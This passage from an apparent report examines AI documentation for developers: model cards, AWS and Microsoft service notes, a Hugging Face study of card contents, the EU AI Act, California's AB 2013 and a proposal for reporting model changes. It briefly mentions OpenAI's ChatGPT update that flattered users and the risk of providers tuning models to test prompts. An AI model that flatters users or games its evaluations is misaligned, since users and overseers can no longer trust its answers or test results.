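A card is less useful if Rosa can't tell whether it describes the model that labelled her photo. In their 2019 study, Cummaudo and colleagues proposed that every response carry an identifier. The developer could send it to a second endpoint to look up details of the model, such as its version number, its training date and the labels it uses. They also wanted developers to be able to request the model as it stood on a particular date, so Rosa's app could keep using the one she had tested.

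Rosa could store the identifier next to each photo's labels. Suppose her users have two million photos, and she learns from a new card that one earlier version often missed small dogs. If that version labelled 300,000 of the photos, she could send only those again. At $15 per 10,000 images, this would cost $450, compared with $3,000 for the whole collection.

Rosa could pick out those photos using only the version number that Rekognition returns with its labels. From the lookup, she would also learn how that version differed. She would still have to trust the provider that the identifier belongs to the model that produced the labels, and the provider would have to keep its old cards online.

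Cummaudo and colleagues also suggested reporting some failure limits in the service's response. A service could return an error such as "too many objects" or "unknown object" instead of a list of weak guesses. They acknowledged that a model may not always detect these cases. When it does, developers see the warning even if they never open the documentation.

### What Amazon and Microsoft publish

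Amazon introduced its AI Service Cards in November 2022. The first three covered matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing US English, according to AWS (2022).

The face-matching card would matter to Rosa's feature for finding friends. It covers the Rekognition release current on 30 October 2024 and includes error rates from an outside laboratory, iBeta, which tested six groups of people, divided by skin tone and gender, at a similarity threshold of 95. AWS reports the lowest result for any group. In every group, at least 99.97185 percent of pairs showing the same person scored above the threshold, and at least 99.99988 percent of pairs showing different people scored below it.

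The second figure means that at most 1.2 in a million pairs of different people produced a false match. A search compares one face with every face in a collection, so the expected number of false matches is the collection's size multiplied by that rate. At 1.2 in a million, a search of a million faces would return about one wrong person on average. A search of 200 friends' faces would return a wrong person about once in 4,000 searches.

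Rosa can't count on those rates, because the laboratory used sharp, well-lit photos with nothing covering the face. For searching photo collections, AWS suggests that customers may accept a lower threshold, such as 80, which would find more friends but let through more false matches. The card has no results for that threshold or for ordinary snapshots. It lists many things that make matching harder, including head pose, sunglasses and makeup, but not how much each one affects the results.

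AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* card, for a language model that also accepts images, applies to the release of 2 December 2025. It gives results for three sets of prompts that try to provoke bad answers:

- more than 98 percent safe responses to 6,400 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and animal abuse
- more than 95 percent safe responses to 8,500 toxic prompts
- 95.8 percent safe responses to 1,400 prompts that invite biased answers

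The prompts are Amazon's own, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The card is also much less precise about ordinary mistakes. AWS reports only that its Nova models "perform well" on factual knowledge, given the limits of the technology. It describes a strict measure of robustness but does not publish a score. Under this measure, the model gets credit for a question only if it also answers every slightly reworded version correctly. Rosa would want that score because her users' photos and her own prompts will vary in small ways.

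In the card, AWS promises to notify customers of new versions of Nova 2 Lite and give them time to switch, but it doesn't specify how much time. This is still an improvement, because Amazon had previously disclosed no versioning protocol for its Nova models.

Microsoft's transparency note for image analysis describes particular weaknesses, such as a poor grasp of motion, but gives no error rates. Microsoft evidently has them, since it states in the note that it calculates precision and recall on several datasets and compares each model with earlier versions. It also reports that its models work well for people of every race, gender, age and culture, and that wrong gender and age labels are "very rare", but a developer can't tell whether that means one photo in a thousand or one in a million.

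| Document | Measured failure rates | Test data | Training-data sources | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, face matching | For the worst of six groups | Clear, well-lit faces; no sample size | Not named | Release current on 30 October 2024 |
| AWS, Nova 2 Lite | For unsafe answers | Mostly Amazon's own prompts, some with sample sizes | General categories, such as licensed and public data | Release current on 2 December 2025 |
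| Microsoft, image analysis | None | Public, internal and customer-donated images, not named | Not named | Names the model behind version 4.0; no date for the tests |
| Perspective, sample model card from 2018 | By identity term, for two versions | Artificial sentences from a published method | Names two sources | Versions 1 and 5 |

The oldest document in the table is in some ways the most informative, although researchers wrote it to demonstrate their own proposal. Amazon publishes a separate summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite*, an evaluation by an Irish research group, found that the summary describes the data too generally and does not list the large public datasets individually.

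System cards from the companies that build leading language models are usually much longer because they report extensive testing for dangerous abilities and misuse. Those tests do not help Rosa much if none of them resembles describing a blurred photo of a dog. A developer may also be unable to match the results to the model snapshot she calls, as with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.

### What people leave blank

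Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, encourages everyone who uploads one to include a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, or about 43 percent, had a card on 1 October 2022. (The paper's text gives 44.2 percent, which does not match its counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

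The researchers searched for keywords to see which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards (percent) | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

People who wrote model cards usually described how they had trained a model but not where it fails. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling. Anyone could download most of these models, so fear of helping competitors is unlikely to explain the missing limitations.

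Liang and colleagues found test results in only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections, or about 4 percent of all cards, though their method looked for sentences on a theme and may have missed results in tables. The results they found tended to be averages over a whole test set, which would hide a problem with a specific kind of input, such as small dogs at night.

Of the limitations sections, 30.1 percent discussed weaknesses in the data and 27.2 percent discussed weaknesses in the model. Disclaimers, such as a warning that a model was "not intended for production", appeared in 11.6 percent of all limitations sections but in 89.2 percent of those for the 100 most downloaded models. A disclaimer can prevent a dangerous use, but it does not help a developer predict which inputs will cause errors.

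### What happened when 42 models got better cards

The 100 most popular models had cards averaging 521 words, compared with 191 overall. A good card may attract users, or well-staffed teams may produce both better models and better cards. To find out which, Liang and colleagues ran an experiment with 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a very short one.

One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. The comparison removes changes that affected the whole site:

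effect = change for models with new cards − change for models without

In the first group, downloads rose by 2.2 percent for models with new cards and 2.4 percent for those without, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second group, downloads rose by 29.0 percent for models with new cards (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

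Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first group. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. The second group had only 16 models, so one or two that became popular by chance could account for much of the rise. The experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

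Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card works. If a developer reads that a model fails on night photos and chooses another one, the card has been useful even though it reduced the model's downloads. A better experiment would ask developers to choose among several models for a task, giving half the developers detailed cards and the rest short ones, and then test the chosen models on photos from that task.

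*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the papers on model cards and datasheets each have more than 2,000 citations. That is evidence of their influence on researchers, but not evidence that anyone filled in a card well or made a better decision after reading one.

### The cost of filling in the forms

The 42 cards took an average of 40 minutes each, or 28 hours in total, so lack of time is a poor excuse for having no card. But 40 minutes leaves little time for new tests, and the most useful part of Elm's card was a table that required 5,000 labelled photos.

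Datasheets can take much longer. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full datasheets for three popular datasets, but concludes that the approach would not scale to a larger collection with limited resources. It uses a shorter form, the data brief, for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an organisation should not admit any training dataset to its registry without a datasheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding only a few security questions to datasheets, because the existing questions already cover some of the same ground.

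Software could produce part of this documentation, but the original proposals differ on how much. Arnold and colleagues imagined automating nearly the whole FactSheet as part of building and running a service. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people think about their choices, ideally before collecting any data.

About 85 percent of the environmental impact sections in the Hugging Face cards came from tools that trained the model and then wrote part of the card. Without those tools, fewer than 100 of the 32,111 cards would have had such a section. This is some evidence that automation works well for facts that a computer already records, such as a version number, a date or an energy estimate. Automation could also recalculate Elm's miss rate on night photos after every update, but only after a person had decided that those photos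 mattered and labelled a set of them.

### Stale cards and flattering numbers

A card that is accurate when written can be misleading a year later. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* card, for the service that reads identity documents, still described the release of 7 November 2022. A customer could not tell from the card whether the service had gone unchanged for more than three and a half years or the card was out of date. Following the FactSheet rule of issuing a new version with every change would remove this doubt. AWS does print the date, so readers can see that the card may be out of date.

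The other common criticism is that cards are a form of marketing. When Amazon launched its service cards, VentureBeat quoted a comment that companies needed transparency "because otherwise they won't be competitive." The danger is that a company will publish results only for conditions in which its product does well, though a commercial motive is not a problem in itself. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standards were unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They also recommended outside audits.

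A reader can check for this by looking for a number that makes the product look bad. Elm's card has one, the 41 percent miss rate for small dogs at night. Amazon's face-matching card helpfully gives the result for the group with the worst results, but only for easy photos. Microsoft's note openly describes several weaknesses but doesn't measure them.

Even a flattering figure is useful if the company describes the test that produced it. In its 2019 dispute with Raji and Buolamwini over gender labels, Amazon gave outsiders little to check. Its face-matching card now lists the laboratory, the threshold, the type of photo and the lowest rates. A researcher could repeat the test at the same threshold on dimly lit snapshots and publish the difference in results.

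Cards may also neglect the people a model affects. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that such documentation mainly serves practitioners and regulators. Rosa's users will probably never read a card for the service behind her app. If the service often fails to recognise their friends in dim light, they will find out only if she reads the card, tests the service on similar photos and tells them.

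## Disclosure required by law

Model cards and service cards are voluntary, so a provider can leave out what it prefers not to publish. The European Union's AI Act and a California law known as AB 2013 make some disclosure mandatory. Both deal mainly with training data and with models that generate text, images or sound. They would help Rosa more with the language model that writes her photo descriptions than with the image service that labels her photos, and neither would give her a miss rate for dogs.

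### What a developer can ask for under the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which other firms build into their own products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

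The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text of the law as of 27 July 2026. The provider of a general-purpose AI model must adopt a copyright policy and prepare three documents.

| Document | Who may see it | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request, national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models | Training, testing and the results of evaluations |
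| Documentation for developers | Firms that intend to build the model into an AI system | Capabilities and limitations, plus a list of required items |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | The content used for training |

Rosa could ask for the second document if she offers her app in the EU. It is meant to help firms like hers integrate the model and meet their own legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Recital 101*. Providers must give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which sounds like a duty to disclose failure limits.

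The list of required items is much weaker. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters and acceptable use policy. It also covers the maximum size of inputs and outputs, which is a usage limit, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data. It has no item for error rates, test results or notice of changes. Evaluation results belong in the first document, which Rosa cannot see.

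The list is a minimum. If a provider knew that its model often missed small dogs at night but told developers only the maximum image size, Rosa could argue that it had not given her a good understanding of the model's limitations. But the Act doesn't define a good understanding, and providers may protect trade secrets in this document. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

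The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives providers a standard way to comply. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate method. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, in which each entry is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or developers. Developers may see the entries on the type, origin and curation of the training data, while many details of the training process are for authorities only. Signatories promise to send developers the entries marked for them within 14 days of a request, except in unusual circumstances.

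Rosa therefore has to know that the form exists and ask for it. Outside researchers have no such right, so they cannot easily check whether the answers are accurate or compare them across providers. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

### What goes into the public summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is openly licensed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The form has three sections and covers all stages of training, including later fine-tuning.

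The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of content, the general characteristics of the data and the amount of each type. The provider picks the amount from three very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that range could have been trained on up to 10,000 times as much text as another.

The second section lists the sources, with a different level of detail for each kind.

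| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones, and a description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already public or the provider chooses to publish them; otherwise a general description |
| Websites | The crawlers (programs that collect pages), the collection period, the kinds of content and the main domain names |
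| Users of the provider's products | Which products and which types of data |
| Output of other AI models | The names of general-purpose models on the EU market, or a description of other models |

The third section covers how the provider handled copyright and removed illegal content.

The domain list is the most concrete part. Providers must name the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Small and medium-sized firms must name the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A large provider that scraped pictures from 50,000 domains would list 5,000 of them, while a small provider would list 1,000. If the list consisted mostly of stock-photo agencies, Rosa would know to test the model on blurred phone photos.

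A developer cannot tell how much each domain contributed, because providers don't have to disclose the exact mix. A summary could name a site full of night photography without revealing whether its pictures made up 5 percent of the data or 0.005 percent. The form also requires little detail about licensed sources, which nearly every company in the 2025 Index left out. The European Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the contracts because they signed them, but developers, who didn't sign them, learn little.

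One of the Commission's stated aims is to help developers judge how diverse the data is. But the level of detail is much more useful to a photographer checking whether a provider scraped her website than to a developer choosing test photos. The entry on user data is more practical for Rosa because it shows whether the provider trains on data from its own products, including conversations with its models.

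Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, and state which models it covers. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data calls for a significant change. A model's behaviour can change faster than that. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update after three days. A new system prompt or a stricter filter would not require an update to the summary, because neither involves training data.

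### Dates, powers and the first summaries

These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. For models on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended law. If providers can't recover some of the information about an older model despite their best efforts, the European Commission lets them state and justify the gap.

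Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

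The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened a reporting channel for firms that build on general-purpose AI models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Rosa could use this channel if a provider ignored her request for documentation.

The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It chose companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv also reports that many developers had so far supplied only sketchy information or none. These reports show that compliance was poor at a good number of companies, but they don't give a compliance rate, because the Commission did not choose a representative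 sample and Euractiv does not report how many other companies had complied.

Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* contrasts the vague disclosures of leading commercial developers with the detailed forms that Hugging Face and other open-source providers published. AIAL's criticism of Amazon's summary for Nova 2 Lite also suggests that a provider can produce a summary that falls short of the template. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

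### Instructions for high-risk systems

The part of the AI Act closest to Rosa's questions applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, policing or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider of such a system must supply instructions that include:

- the accuracy that users can expect, and how the provider measured it
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
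- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
- when appropriate, relevant information about the training and test data
- changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system

A table like Elm's, which gives miss rates by lighting and size, would fit the first two items well. The last item requires a provider to describe only the changes it planned from the start, so a model replacement decided on a year later would not be covered.

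These rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Most high-risk systems on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

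The duty also falls on whoever provides the finished system, which is often the developer. For example, a firm selling software that transcribes job interviews with a cloud speech service and ranks the applicants has to write the software's instructions. If the speech service makes far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, as five services did in 2020, the firm needs to know that to describe its own product's accuracy. Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component commits to provide the information and technical access the firm needs. This requirement will apply on the same delayed dates.

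### Services that fall between the rules

Many of the services in the earlier studies are neither general-purpose models nor high-risk systems. An image labeller chooses from a fixed list of labels and does not generate language. Speech transcription produces text, but the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include an example of a transcription model that falls outside the definition. The model exceeds the computing threshold but is excluded because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

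The EU's AI Act requires no documentation for most commercial cloud AI services. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it was preparing the Act, that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements.

Providers and business users of some narrow services have duties towards the public. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic speech and images. The Commission also says that a business using emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. Neither rule would help a developer find out how often a service is wrong.

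A developer may not be able to tell which rules apply. Version 4.0 of Microsoft's image service, for example, can write captions as well as return labels. Whether its model counts as general-purpose depends on how much computation Microsoft used and how wide a range of tasks the model can handle. Two services that return the same labels could fall under different rules because their models differ.

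### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems and services made available to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid, with exceptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence. The developer of the system must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website. The statute lists twelve items, which come down to:

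- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range, and their types
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and the reason for it
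- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

For labelled data, the "types" are the types of labels. Disclosing them would help answer Rosa's question about what an image service can return, but the law almost certainly does not cover image labellers because they don't generate content.

One advantage of AB 2013 over the EU summary is that the developer must post documentation before releasing a substantial modification, which includes any update that materially changes how the system works or performs. Rosa could treat new documentation as a cue to rerun her tests. But she would have to check the page herself, and the documentation would describe the data rather than the change in behaviour.

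The statute has no template, so companies decide how much detail a high-level summary needs. It also sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published statements by early 2026. Google's statement that it may train on copyrighted material and consumer information answers two of the yes-or-no items, but a developer can't predict much from it.

xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague for a company to know how much detail is enough. California defended the law as a requirement to publish basic facts about a commercial product. The judge's refusal in March 2026 to suspend the law settles only whether it stays in force during the case, and xAI's appeal was still pending in late November.

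The complaint that California's law is vague has some merit, because "public court records" and a list of every legal website could both count as a description of sources. The EU's form addresses this by requiring providers to name the top 10 percent of domains while letting them keep the exact mix private. A similar template in California would make statements easier to compare and clearly limit what companies have to reveal.

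### How the rules match a developer's needs

| Rule | Failure limits | Origin of the data | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation for developers | A general duty to explain limitations, with no required error rates | Type, provenance and curation | The document must stay current, but developers get no notice |
| EU public summary | None | Main sources, without the exact mix | Updates after further training, at least every six months |
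| EU instructions for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Accuracy, and known circumstances that affect it | Relevant information, when appropriate | Changes planned at the first assessment |
| California's AB 2013 | None | Sources or owners, in summary | A new statement before a substantial modification, about the data only |

Lawmakers require the most disclosure about the origin of training data, where copyright holders pressed for it. They require much less about failure limits and least about changes to a service, even though a provider knows exactly when it replaces a model or edits a system prompt.

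### A proposal for reporting changes

Abraham and Bucknall trace this last gap to two problems. Laws and codes refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly stating how much behaviour must change to qualify. They also focus on the model, while users deal with a larger system of prompts, filters and routing. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
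|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark result or refusal behaviour shifts beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, search component, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed time |

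The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because it needs no measurement. If a provider tightened its image filter on 3 May, it would have to report the change even if its own tests showed no effect. Rosa could then check whether her app still describes photos of children at the beach.

How reliably the drift trigger works depends on the threshold regulators set. Suppose a provider sends its model 1,000 prompts asking for a particular format, and the model complies 98 percent of the time. If the true rate stays the same, two such tests will usually differ by less than about 1.2 percentage points. A threshold of 3 points would therefore catch a real fall to 93 percent and seldom raise a false alarm. With only 100 prompts, the margin grows to about 3.9 points, so chance alone could set off the trigger.

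If a provider compares each update only with the one before, compliance could fall by 2 points ten times in a row without ever crossing a 3-point threshold. Using the last documented version as the baseline would prevent this.

Abraham and Bucknall present their thresholds as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. A test made up of coding tasks and refusals might miss an update that makes a model flatter users, as OpenAI's did. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts. Rotating the prompts, or giving qualified outsiders a private set, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

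A disclosure rule can't make a provider report a change it doesn't know about, such as the routing fault in Anthropic's servers in 2025. Outside tests would still be necessary, but many providers' terms of service may restrict them. Abraham and Bucknall therefore pair the triggers with a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

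These conditions would protect a university group that repeated *Gender Shades* on today's services, but they might not protect Rosa. If she compared three services to choose one for her app and then published the results, a provider could argue that her purpose was commercial, even though her results could be just as useful to other developers. A rule based on whether the test is honest and repeatable would cover her as well.

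### Cost and secrecy

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that the triggers would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit the flexibility that silent updates give them. They answer that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under rules for reporting changes, though they don't claim AI carries the same risks.

That comparison supports the principle, but it is weaker evidence about how much work compliance would take. A provider that adjusts its filters or routing 20 times a week would have to log more than 1,000 changes a year, and few developers would read them all. Software would need to be able to filter the log so that Rosa could receive only the entries for models she uses. The capability trigger would take the most work, since a full evaluation takes far longer than a log entry. Regulators could begin with component changes and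 require tests only for larger ones.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to reporting changes than to describing training data. A provider can announce that it has changed a system prompt without publishing the prompt, just as Google announces new labelling models without describing how it built them. Routing is more sensitive, because frequent entries could reveal how a company manages its costs. Notices about safety filters could also prompt attackers to look for new weaknesses. A short delay or a less specific entry would resolve most of these cases, and developers would still learn when they need to test again.
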